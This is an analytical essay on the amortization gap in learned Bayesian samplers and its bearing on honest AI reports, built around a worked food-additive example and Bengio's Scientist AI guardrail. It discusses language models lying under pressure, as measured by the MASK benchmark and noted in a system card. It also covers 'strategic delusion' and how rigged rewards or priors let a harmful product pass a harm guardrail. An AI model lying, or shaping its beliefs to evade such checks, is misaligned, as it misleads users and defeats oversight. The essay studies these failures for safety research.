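# The amortization gap between learned posterior samplers and the exact Bayesian posterior, and what it means for honest AI reports

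## Exact posteriors, learned samplers and the reports read from them

Bayesian inference is a method for revising the probabilities of competing hypotheses as evidence comes in. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data, and uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior, which is the probability of each hypothesis afterwards. Two people who agree on the prior, and on how probable each hypothesis makes the data, must therefore agree on the posterior, whatever they would like to be true. Because of this property, some AI safety researchers propose AI systems that answer questions by stating posterior probabilities. The right answer would then depend only on the prior and the data, not on the effects the answer might have.

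Nobody can compute the exact posterior except in small problems, so researchers train a neural network to approximate it and take their answers from the network. The divergence between the network's distribution and the exact posterior is called the inference gap. Loosely, the whole gap is also called the "amortization gap", but strictly that term covers only the part that arises because one shared network sets the output for every input.

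### A posterior small enough to compute

Suppose a food company plans to sell a new additive and asks an AI system for the probability that it will cause liver damage in buyers. There are three theories about what the additive does. Theory 1 is that the body breaks it down into inert compounds. Theory 2 is that one of the breakdown products injures people with a common gene variant. Theory 3 is that the additive builds up in the liver. The company has run one feeding trial in rats, and the animals' liver enzymes were mildly raised.

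| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of the trial result | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: inert | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.467 | 0.01 |
| 2: gene variant | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.30 |
| 3: build-up | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.200 | 0.90 |

The likelihood is the probability of the observed result on the assumption that a given theory is true. With h for a hypothesis and D for the data, Bayes' rule reads

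P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

The denominator, P(D), is called the evidence or marginal likelihood. It is the sum of prior times likelihood over every hypothesis, here 0.14 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.30, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The trial lowered the probability of theory 1 by a third and doubled that of theory 3.

The AI proposals at issue base the prior on simplicity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prior in which a theory's probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable, and the data must favor it by the same factor before the two are equally probable.

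The company asked about harm, not about which theory is true, so it needs the posterior predictive. This is the probability of an outcome y, averaged over all the theories, with each theory weighted by its posterior probability.

P(y | D) = Σ P(y | h) × P(h | D)

For the additive, this comes to 0.467 × 0.01 + 0.333 × 0.30 + 0.200 × 0.90, or 0.285. In *Generative Flow Networks*, a doctoral thesis on the samplers described below, Deleu (2024) states that the formula requires the old data to add nothing to the prediction once the theory is given.

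In the additive case, averaging over the three theories puts the chance of harm at 0.285, while anyone who adopted only theory 1, the most probable, would put it at 0.01. Bengio and colleagues rest much of their safety case on this contrast. They argue that ordinary training methods let a network settle on any one of several explanations that fit the data equally well, and that if a discarded explanation was the one that predicted harm, the network will be confidently wrong. Nearly two thirds of the 0.285 comes from theory 3, the least probable theory. An approximation that gets the two leading theories roughly right but neglects the third can therefore appear to match the posterior well and still badly misestimate the chance of harm, the one quantity the company asked for.

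### Why nobody does this sum at scale

With three theories, the denominator is quick to compute. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) describes how the computation grows. If the unknown can take K values, a program can enumerate them, and most of the computation goes into the denominator. When a neural network supplies the likelihoods, the program may have to run K separate networks over the same data, which is practical only while K is modest. When the unknown is a vector of continuous numbers, the sum in the denominator becomes an integral, and if that integral involves neural networks, it generally cannot be evaluated exactly.

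Scientific hypotheses are harder than either case. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 10^60 feasible small molecules, so a program cannot list even the candidate drugs, let alone the theories of how each one acts. A question also leaves most of the relevant facts unstated. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the probability that the grass is wet given rain is easy to state, but the probability of rain given wet grass depends on every other way the grass could have got wet, including sprinklers that nobody mentioned. A hundred unstated yes-or-no facts have about 10^30 joint settings. Bookkeeping helps in special cases, but as Deleu notes, computing such conditional probabilities is NP-hard in general, which means no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows.

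The difficulty lies entirely in computing the denominator. Prior times likelihood is often easy to compute for a given theory, and so is the ratio between two theories. For example, theory 3 has 0.06/0.14, or 43%, of the probability of theory 1, and calculating this doesn't require a sum over all the alternatives. Approximate methods use such ratios to compare theories freely, but they don't guarantee that every theory that matters has been considered.

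Markov chain Monte Carlo, the long-established approach, moves through the space of hypotheses by small random changes, so that in the long run it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Jain and colleagues point out that when the probable hypotheses form small, well-separated clusters (the "modes" of the distribution), a chain can take exponentially long to move between them. It also has to start again for every new question.

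Amortization moves computation into training. Researchers train one network to do inference for all inputs instead of solving each one separately, and after training, a new input needs only a single forward pass. The simplest version uses ordinary regression. Jain and colleagues point out that if someone can sample from a distribution, a network trained by squared error on the sampled values will converge on their average, given enough capacity and training. For example, if the values 0.01, 0.30 and 0.90 appear in the proportions 467 to 333 to 200, the network's output converges to 0.285. A network trained on many related questions may also learn regularities that apply to questions outside the training set, which a Markov chain started from scratch cannot do. But using the same parameters for every input is also a source of error, since parameters that suit one input may not suit another.

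### Two measures of distance

Suppose training has left the company's AI system with a learned distribution, Q, that gives the three theories probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. The exact posterior after n observations, P_n, gives them 0.467, 0.333 and 0.200. How far apart are the two distributions?

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For a finite list of hypotheses, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is (0.083 + 0.067 + 0.150)/2 = 0.15. The probability of the event "theory 3 is true" differs by this amount, since it is 0.20 under P_n and 0.05 under Q.

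The KL divergence, named for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions:

KL(Q to P_n) = Σ Q(h) × log [Q(h) / P_n(h)].

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. For the additive, the three terms are 0.090, 0.073 and −0.069, which add up to 0.094 nats.

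The negative term belongs to theory 3, which Q underweights. KL(Q to P_n) weights each theory by its probability under Q, so a theory with little probability under Q adds little to the sum, and the only penalty comes from the excess probability on the others. KL(P_n to Q) weights by P_n instead, so theory 3 contributes 0.277, and the other two theories lower the total to 0.140. If Q dropped theory 3 altogether and kept the other two in their correct ratio, KL(Q to P_n) would be only 0.223 nats, while KL(P_n to Q) would be infinite. The direction a training scheme minimizes therefore considerably affects which mistakes the trained network makes.

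### Three ways to train the imitation

A variational network takes in an observation and outputs the parameters of an approximate posterior from a family chosen beforehand, such as the mean and variance of a bell curve. It is trained to minimize KL(Q to P_n). Nobody can compute P_n, but Deleu sets out an identity that makes the training possible. The log evidence equals the KL divergence plus the evidence lower bound, which involves only Q and the easily computed product of prior and likelihood. The evidence does not depend on the network, so raising the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount. In the additive case, the log evidence is log 0.30, or −1.204, and the bound for Q is −1.298, so the shortfall is the 0.094 nats computed above. In a real problem the log evidence is unknown, so engineers see the −1.298 but cannot directly tell how much of it is shortfall. Jain and colleagues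 add that networks trained in this direction tend to drop modes of the posterior, sometimes all but one, as one would expect from the arithmetic of the negative term.

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) learns to build objects step by step so that it produces each finished object with probability proportional to its reward, which must be positive. The object might be a molecule built one fragment at a time, or a causal theory built one arrow at a time. Jain and colleagues connect this to Bayes' rule by setting the reward equal to prior times likelihood. In the additive example, the rewards would be 0.14, 0.10 and 0.06, and a perfectly trained GFlowNet would sample the theories at exactly their posterior rates. Training minimizes a balance loss, a squared mismatch between the probability the network sends toward an object and the object's reward. It produces a sampler and an estimate of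 the total reward, which is the evidence, here 0.30. Because the mismatch can be checked on any object, the training examples need not be ones the network already samples often, and engineers usually mix in some random exploration to find modes the network has missed.

Neural posterior estimation needs only a prior and a simulator, a program that generates data on the assumption that a given theory is true. It never has to evaluate a likelihood, so it suits the many sciences where people can simulate a process but cannot write down the probability of its outcomes. Each training example is made by drawing a theory from the prior, simulating a trial under that theory, and recording both. Out of 10,000 simulated additives, about 1,400 would yield the company's trial result with theory 1 true, 1,000 with theory 2 and 600 with theory 3, and the posterior probabilities are in the same ratio as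 these counts. The network takes in the data, outputs a probability distribution Q over theories, and is trained to maximize the log probability it assigns to the theory that produced each simulated result. Deleu gives the same objective for the "sleep phase" of an older method, the wake-sleep algorithm, and shows that it minimizes the KL divergence from the posterior to Q, the direction that heavily penalizes Q for missing a theory. But the penalty is computed only from simulated cases, and a theory with a prior of one in a million is unlikely to appear among 10,000 of them.

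None of the three schemes is guaranteed to survey all the hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues, who favour GFlowNets for their own design, acknowledge this and compare training to the task of a visually impaired person who must find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. The mountains already found suggest where to look next, but only visiting every spot would guarantee that none had been missed. They distinguish this failure from a milder one, in which the network has found the mountain but has its shape or peak slightly wrong. Either failure could have produced the learned distribution for the additive. Training may have encountered theory 3 only a few times, or it may have found the theory and assigned it too low a probability.

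### The Scientist AI proposal

The most developed plan for an honest AI along these lines is Scientist AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. The 2025 version pairs a world model, which generates weighted theories to explain the data, with an "inference machine", a neural network that takes in a question and a candidate answer and outputs the probability of that answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea. Its Predictor assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements in natural language and is trained to approximate the posterior given a fixed dataset. The designers call it honest in the sense that it approximates that posterior without regard to the effects of its answers. It can answer in one pass, or it can sample sets of intermediate statements, evaluate them and average the results. People could question it directly,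 as they would a forecaster, or use it as a guardrail that blocks an action or answer, including one proposed by a less trustworthy AI, when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The 2025 guardrail compares that probability with a fixed threshold, while the 2026 design uses how much releasing an answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm over the probability of no harm) compared with withholding it.

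### From the world to the number on the screen

The number such a system reports stands at the end of a chain, and something can go wrong at every link.

The chain starts with the true distribution, P*, which governs what happens. In the additive story, theory 3 is true, so the probability of harm under P* is 0.90, though nobody involved knows this.

The exact posterior, P_n, gives 0.285. This is far below 0.90 because one rat trial is not enough to tell the theories apart, not because the reasoning is wrong. Three more independent trials with the same result would raise the exact answer to 0.58, and with enough data it would approach 0.90. This convergence assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. Deleu notes that Bayesian averaging makes this assumption implicitly, and Bengio and colleagues state it as a formal requirement, which they defend by admitting causal models of any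 length. They also state their safety guarantee relative to P_n, not P*, so their theorem does not establish whether the data are sufficient to reveal a given hazard.

A network can represent only some distributions, and the best of those may not equal P_n. The approximation gap is the part of the inference gap that remains even with the best distribution in the network's family. If the additive network can output any three probabilities that add up to one, its family contains the exact posterior and this gap is zero. A more restricted network might have to treat two yes-or-no facts as independent when the posterior gives even odds to both being true or both being false. The closest it can get, measured by KL(Q to P_n), is to put all its probability on one of those two combinations. Recovering the other combination requires a more flexible family, not more training.

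The next distribution, Q, is the one that training produced. For the additive, it implies a probability of harm of 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 0.171. The true distribution plays no part in this step, because the target is P_n. More computation can therefore reduce the error without any new observations of the world, which is why Bengio and colleagues use the term "computational uncertainty" in the 2025 paper.

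To produce its report, a system that answers by sampling draws some theories from Q, looks up the probability of harm under each, and averages. The expected result is 0.171, but with 20 draws the standard error is about 0.05, so reports of 0.12 or 0.22 would be unremarkable. The standard error also doesn't reflect how often the draws miss a theory entirely. Each draw has a 5% chance of being theory 3, so 20 draws miss it 36% of the time (0.95^20). In those runs the system answers as if the theory did not exist. For instance, a run with twelve draws of theory 1 and eight of theory 2 yields a report of 0.126. Twenty draws from the exact posterior would miss theory 3 only about 1% of the time.

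Bengio and colleagues use the letter Q for the whole prediction, including any averaging, but it is useful to separate the learned distribution from the report because their errors need different fixes. More draws bring the report closer to 0.171, not to 0.285. A system that drew a million samples would state the wrong figure very precisely, and anyone who judged its reliability by how well its repeated answers agreed would be falsely reassured.

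A guardrail that blocks the sale of the additive if the probability of harm exceeds 0.20 would block it under the exact posterior but allow it under the learned distribution Q, which puts the probability at 0.171. If the report is based on 20 draws, the guardrail would allow the sale about three times in four with draws from Q and about one time in nine with draws from the exact posterior. Sampling noise could therefore let the additive through even with exact inference, but most of the error comes from what the network learned. The discrepancy between the two distributions, 0.094 nats or a TV of 0.15, would hardly stand out in a table of benchmark results.

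So the company sells the additive. Because theory 3 is true, the buyers' actual risk is 0.90, and people very probably fall ill. An investigator who draws a million samples from the network will find that it had learned the figure 0.171. A statistician can calculate by hand that the prior and the rat trial called for 0.285. Nothing in the training had rewarded a low figure, and nobody had asked for one. Was the system dishonest?

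## Honesty as a faithful report of what the system has learned

By one common standard, the additive system was honest. The distribution it had learned put the probability of harm at 0.171, and it reported that number. People judge each other the same way. They don't call a doctor a liar for sincerely giving a patient a mistaken prognosis.

The argument assumes that honesty depends on whether speakers assert what they believe, whatever the facts are, and that the learned distribution, Q, is what the system believes. If both assumptions are right, a report that matches Q is honest no matter how far Q is from the exact posterior. We call this the sincerity standard.

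### Honesty and truthfulness

The idea that honesty depends on belief rather than fact has a precise form in the work of Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*. They define three properties of an AI system, each of which must hold for every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.

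A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but honesty alone doesn't guarantee that its statements are true. A system with no beliefs that never speaks is honest, undeluded and truthful, so developers also have to aim for one that answers questions. These definitions cover flat assertions, but they extend naturally to probabilities if we call a report honest when it equals the probability the system assigns. By that definition, the additive system is honest but deluded.

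Evans and colleagues would rather require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods" than enforce honesty alone. These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognized as such. One of their reasons is that beliefs are hard to locate in an arbitrary system, and a developer could escape an honesty rule by building a system so opaque that the word "belief" hardly applied to it. Their test also covers statements that convey much more confidence than is justified. Because the exact figure was easy to compute, a reassuring 0.171 might well count as negligent, even if it accurately reflected what the system had learned.

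### The MASK benchmark

Sincerity and accuracy are also distinct in existing systems. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 language models on 1,500 examples. Each example contains a proposition with a checkable answer and a "pressure prompt", written by a person to give the model a reason to misstate that answer, for instance in a press statement. In most examples, the researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two related questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model identifies the position each response takes, and a program compares them. The model counts as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, but not if it dodges the question or has no consistent belief. The benchmark scores accuracy separately by comparing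 the belief with the facts. When the researchers relabeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated verdict 86.4% of the time.

Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, although all three had accurate beliefs in more than 70%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). In the forum post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, the team said it was confident only that honesty does not improve with scale, because other versions of the honesty score gave weaker correlations. The researchers also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked about its earlier answers. Its admissions and denials of lying matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

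The headline score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can score well by dodging questions or by having few beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in only 13.1% of examples, about half the rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was explicitly honest in just 13.9%. In the other 73%, it dodged the question or had no stable belief.

Some later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 avoids lying 95% of the time in its "thinking" mode, against 72% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the honesty of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activations as it wrote. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than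 other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

MASK probably misses some deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that models often lie about something other than the one proposition each example tracks, and that an automated rater that read whole transcripts frequently found lies in those labeled honest. The paper describes this as less serious for comparing models. MASK also misses misleading omissions because it counts them as evasion, according to a comment under the forum version of *The MASK Benchmark*.

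A more important limitation for the additive system is that MASK can't detect a model whose neutral answer is wrong. It compares one answer with another, so it detects only models whose answers change under pressure. The additive system would pass because it would give the sales department and the regulator the same 0.171.

### Is the learned distribution a belief?

Nobody can establish whether a system is sincere without knowing what it believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what a model assesses to be true. Having a system output explicit probabilities does not by itself solve this problem, because those probabilities may differ from what the system believes.

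*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating something inside a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. The criteria are meant for internal states that researchers read with a probe, a small separate model that takes in the network's activations and outputs what the network supposedly believes. We can also apply them to Q.

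Accuracy means being mostly right about settled questions that the system had every chance to learn. The rationale is that beliefs should help explain why the system performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, meaning beliefs well supported by the evidence, but rejected this mainly because reasonableness is much harder to test. Their choice favors the sincerity standard. A network that gets textbook toxicology right can have beliefs, in their sense, and still be badly wrong about one new additive. It would do worse on a test of reasonableness, because the evidence that led it to 0.171 supports 0.285.

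Coherence means obeying the laws of probability and giving the same answer when someone rewords the question. Probes have done badly at this. In earlier work, the two philosophers took a probing method that was over 80% accurate on common facts and added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Q can also be incoherent. The additive network's three probabilities add up to one, but nothing guarantees this for a network that answers any question in English, which might put the chance of liver damage at 0.171 and the chance of no liver damage at 0.75. Bengio and colleagues accept that their Predictor will never represent a perfectly consistent distribution, and they suggest testing it with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments.

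Q has an initial advantage on uniformity, the criterion that one method of reading beliefs should work in every subject, because we always ask the question and read the number. It is less certain that the number means the same thing in every subject. Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, most training text records what people said rather than what is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the network's ability to answer factual questions carries over to subjects where it has seen few directly observed facts.

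The remaining requirement is use, meaning that a belief has to guide what the system does. Experimenters can test this by altering the supposed belief inside the network and checking whether behavior changes to match. When a guardrail blocks or allows a sale according to Q's estimate of harm, Q clearly guides the decision. But the estimate is the output of a long computation, and the internal states that produce it may carry information that the estimate leaves out.

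So it is reasonable to call Q a belief, though more so in some subjects than in others. The sincerity of a report then also comes in degrees, which complicates a standard that was appealing because it was simple.

### Two answers from one system

Scientist AI's single-pass answer may differ from its average over sampled theories. For example, the additive network might give 0.10 in a single pass while the average over sampled theories is 0.171. Either figure would be a faithful report of something the system had learned. A company that always reported the lower figure could therefore mislead its customers even if the system never made an insincere statement.

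MASK's rule for inconsistent answers would not help, because if the two figures count as a conflict, the system has no belief about the additive and cannot lie about it. Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion does better, since it selects whichever figure the guardrail acts on, but an engineer can change which one that is by editing a line of code. Bengio and colleagues have a reason to prefer the average. They regard single-pass answers as fast but potentially incoherent, and brittle in unfamiliar situations, and they expect explicit reasoning to correct some of this. That is a reason to think the average is closer to the exact posterior, but not a reason to think it is more sincere.

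The average also has a weakness. In the 2026 design, a separate component called the Explainer proposes statements, and the Predictor then estimates their probabilities. If the Explainer never proposes theory 3, the average omits it, even if the Predictor would have given it a probability of 0.20. Evans and colleagues describe a similar case among people, in which a company spokesperson says something that she believes but other staff know to be false. One might say that the company has lied even though she hasn't.

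### A sampler trained to be reassuring

So far the errors in Q have been accidents. Now suppose the company is tired of alarming reports and retrains its network. The correct GFlowNet rewards for the three theories are 0.14, 0.10 and 0.06. The engineers multiply each reward by the probability that the additive is harmless if that theory is true, which is 0.99, 0.70 and 0.10 respectively. The new rewards are 0.1386, 0.07 and 0.006. A perfectly trained network will give the theories probabilities of 0.646, 0.326 and 0.028, which puts the chance of harm at 0.129.

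This is exactly the distribution Bayes' rule would give someone who had also learned that the additive caused no harm. The engineers have in effect supplied evidence of safety that nobody observed. Nobody has changed the reporting step, and the system faithfully reports what it has learned.

| System | Harm according to the learned distribution | Harm reported | Honest by the sincerity standard? |
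|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained sampler | 0.171 | 0.171 | Yes |
| Sampler trained on altered rewards | 0.129 | 0.129 | Yes |
| Exact sampler with a doctored report | 0.285 | 0.129 | No |

Altering the rewards and doctoring the report produce the same figure for the same motive, and both get the additive past a guardrail of 0.20, so it is hard to see why only one should count as dishonest.

Evans and colleagues call this kind of failure "strategic delusion". A system that must be honest but would gain from stating a falsehood can do both by believing it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards both honesty and certain false statements will favor networks that believe those statements. A developer could also do it deliberately, and release the system where its delusions mislead users most and interfere least with its own work. Evans and colleagues define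 an AI lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure toward truth. This definition doesn't mention belief, so by their definitions an honest system can lie.

A defender of the sincerity standard can reply that the company is lying and the system is only its tool. This reply preserves the definition, but buyers want to know whether they can rely on the number, and they could no longer learn that from a certificate of sincerity.

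The defender might also deny that the distorted distribution is a belief. If the same network used a 20% chance of build-up when planning a follow-up liver study, the 0.028 would fail the tests of coherence and use, and reporting it would be insincere. This argument works when the distortion is confined to a few questions, but if training has shifted every related answer in the same direction, none of them would contradict the report.

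Bengio and colleagues would not allow the altered rewards. They require a training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes, and forbid training signals based on the consequences of an answer. Both rules would help buyers, but they govern what Q should match and how it is trained, and a system can break either one while reporting Q exactly.

### Knowledge that never reaches the report

A network can also hold information that its stated probabilities omit. Suppose its activations encode the fact that the additive resembles compounds known to build up in the liver, but its answer about harm doesn't use it. Ordinary training could produce such a network, because people can grade only the answers they can check. On those questions, a network that reports what it has worked out may give the same answers as one that reports what a human expert would conclude, so the grades can't favor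 the first. Their answers differ only where the experts are wrong or don't know enough to answer, which is where an honest AI would be most useful. Researchers call the task of getting the first kind of network "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer, beginning with the training data. Their design records "a toxicologist wrote that the additive is safe" separately from "the additive is safe". Whenever the data record that someone made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its possible explanations, and the Predictor must give it a probability. A user can then ask whether the additive is safe, rather than what a toxicologist would say about it.

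They also rely on explicit reasoning. When the system averages over explanations, the probabilities of the intermediate statements feed directly into the final answer, and training adjusts the network through them. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion breaks the consistency that training enforces. For example, if a system gave theory 3 a probability of 0.20 and harm under theory 3 a probability of 0.90, it would be penalized for putting the overall chance of harm at 0.10, because theory 3 alone contributes 0.18. A single-pass answer doesn't show the intermediate probabilities needed for this check.

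Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not fully solve ELK. A network may represent things that can't be put into words, and these could influence its answers without appearing in its explanations. They argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden aim would have to distort many answers in a coordinated way to do serious damage. But that argument doesn't establish honesty, since a single omission is enough to make a report insincere.

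Critics of an earlier version of Bengio's proposal argued that the main difficulty is finding out whether a hypothesis predicts harm, and that better Bayesian inference helps little with this unless people can read the hypotheses. A large Bayesian network is no easier to read than an ordinary one. One defender suggested learning many candidate definitions of harm and blocking any action that was harmful under a plausible candidate, so that the right definition would only need to be among them. The critics answered that the candidates would also include definitions such as "harm is whatever would confuse a human", and that a system applying those would block nearly everything useful.

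The 2026 design expresses its hypotheses in natural language to meet the demand for legibility. How well this works depends largely on whether the network uses words as people do. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because a private meaning for "liver damage" would fit badly with the measurements, paraphrases and translations that the ordinary meaning helps explain. They present this as an assumption to test in any working system.

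On Herrmann and Levinstein's account, whether the additive report is insincere depends on how the network uses the hidden resemblance. If that information shapes other answers, it is arguably a belief, and a figure of 0.171 that ignores it misreports what the system believes. If the network never uses it, the report is mistaken but not insincere. A reader can't tell which case applies from the figure alone and would have to examine the network's internals.

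## Honesty as closeness to the exact posterior, or to the best affordable one

A statistician can check the additive report without examining the network. The prior and the rat trial imply a 0.285 chance of harm, but the system reported 0.171. Under the posterior standard, honesty means agreement with the exact posterior, P_n, so the report was off by 0.114, whatever the network had learned.

Bengio and colleagues take P_n as their honest reference because it has no reporting policy. Its answers are fixed by the prior, the candidate theories and the data, whereas a person can believe one thing and decide to say another. By "honest", Bengio and colleagues mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they explicitly allow honest answers to be mistaken.

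The posterior standard also avoids the dispute over what counts as a belief. "The probability of liver damage under P_n is above 0.20" is a mathematical statement, and the prior and the data determine whether it is true, though working that out may be very hard. The same goes for posterior probabilities of things nobody can observe directly, such as an executive's intentions.

### The training target

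Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a requirement on J, the quantity that training reduces:

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than P_n.

Here Q stands for the system's answers to a whole set of questions. An objective can fail the requirement by having several minima. For example, if engineers scored a network only on whether the one theory it named could explain the trial, any of the three theories would get a full score. An objective can also have a single minimum in the wrong place, as with the company's altered rewards, whose minimum puts the chance of harm at 0.129.

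The squared difference between Q and P_n, averaged over all the questions, would satisfy the requirement, but nobody can compute it without knowing P_n. Designers therefore need an objective that they can compute and that is still zero only when Q equals P_n.

Even then, the requirement specifies where training should end but not how close it gets. Any network that stops short of that point has J above zero, so on a strict reading no real system is honest. Bengio and colleagues also define a looser condition, epistemic caution, which covers only cases where the system is confident and P_n is not. With their tolerance set at 0.2, an answer fails if it is below 0.10 when P_n is above 0.20, or above 0.90 when P_n is below 0.80. They want such failures to become vanishingly rare as training continues. The two additive reports, 0.171 and 0.129, would not count as failures because they are wrong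 without being confident.

### Why the reference is not the truth

P_n is a better reference for honesty than the true distribution, P*, because P_n depends only on information that the system had. P* gives a 0.90 chance of harm for this additive. Suppose a system reports 0.90 for every additive it is asked about, without reading any data. If honesty meant matching P*, that system would be honest about this additive, and the statistician who worked out 0.285 would be dishonest for lacking information that nobody had.

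An exact posterior can still be badly wrong, for different reasons. In the additive case there are too few data, which more trials would fix. If nobody had thought of theory 3, the exact posterior over the other two theories would put the chance of harm at 0.131, and further trials with the same result would move it toward theory 2's figure of 0.30 but never above it. If the prior gave theory 3 one chance in a million, it would take 67 trials with the same result for theory 3 to become as probable as theory 2. In each case people would be hurt even though a system that reported P_n exactly would be honest by the posterior standard.

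### Is a miss the same as a lie?

One objection to judging honesty by closeness to the exact posterior is that it confuses inaccuracy with dishonesty. A poorly trained sampler seems like a doctor who gives a mistaken prognosis without lying.

Bengio and colleagues largely agree with this use of "honest". They describe harms from too little data or computing power as "honest but uncoordinated mistakes", so in their usage a system can miss P_n by accident and remain honest. Their definition therefore combines an aim (no strategy behind the answer) with a result (closeness to P_n), and a system can have one without the other. If careless training had produced the same distribution as the company's altered rewards, both samplers would report 0.129 and be equally far from P_n, so no one could tell from the distance alone which error was accidental.

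So the complaint is right about blame, but it is a weaker objection to using P_n as a reference, because buyers face the same risk either way. Measuring the distance from P_n also reveals the altered rewards, which a test of sincerity would miss.

### Whose prior?

The choice of prior causes more trouble. The philosopher Jackson points out in *Settling the Unsettled* that traditional Bayesianism lets two people start from different priors and disagree about the same evidence without either being irrational. Each prior has its own exact posterior, and therefore its own honest answer.

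The company could exploit this. Its engineers could have multiplied the prior, rather than the rewards, by each theory's chance of no harm, changing the prior from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to about 0.822, 0.166 and 0.012. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the distribution that the altered rewards produced, with a 0.129 chance of harm. The sampler that looked corrupt is therefore an exact posterior sampler for a different prior, and it meets the posterior standard if the company publishes that prior as its own.

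Bengio and colleagues respond by requiring a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favors short descriptions, that takes no account of what would happen if people acted on the answers. This rules out the company's prior, since the engineers chose it for its effect on the report. But the rule concerns how people choose a prior, which nobody can verify from the numbers alone. Bengio and colleagues also prove that P_n treats possible futures alike when the prior does not distinguish between them. The proof works for any prior, including a rigged one, and they say that P_n is neutral only to the extent that the prior is even. Their safety claims exclude deliberately engineered priors and datasets.

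Even a prior chosen in good faith is not fully neutral, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. In an earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio notes that a theory already in the scientific literature can be described briefly with a citation, whereas a new theory has to be spelled out. If injury through a gene variant is a known mechanism and this kind of build-up is not, theory 3 starts at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to the rats.

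More evidence reduces the disagreement. After a second trial with the same result, the original prior gives 0.42 and the company's prior gives 0.21, just enough for a guardrail set at 0.20 to block the sale. But the company asked after one trial. At that point, buyers learn something useful from "honest relative to this prior" only if somebody fixed and published the prior before the company knew what that prior would imply.

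### Nobody can always compute it

Even if everyone accepts the prior, no fast method can match P_n on every question, and the proofs cover approximate answers as well as exact ones.

*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) reviews the classic results, which concern Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with a table giving each variable's probability for every setting of its direct causes. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard by showing that they can encode logical puzzles. To encode a formula built from yes-or-no variables, the network sets each variable by a fair coin toss and adds one more variable that is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that this added variable is true is above zero only if some combination of coin tosses satisfies the formula. A method that could always compute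 such probabilities quickly could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even estimating a probability to within a fixed margin is NP-hard, for any margin below one half. This is because such estimates could be used to solve the puzzle. Suppose the formula is known to be true, and we estimate the probability that its first variable is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5 and the error is less than 0.5, the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes that variable true. If the estimate is lower, some solution makes it false. We can fix the variable accordingly and repeat with the next one until we have a full solution. Random sampling doesn't help either, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

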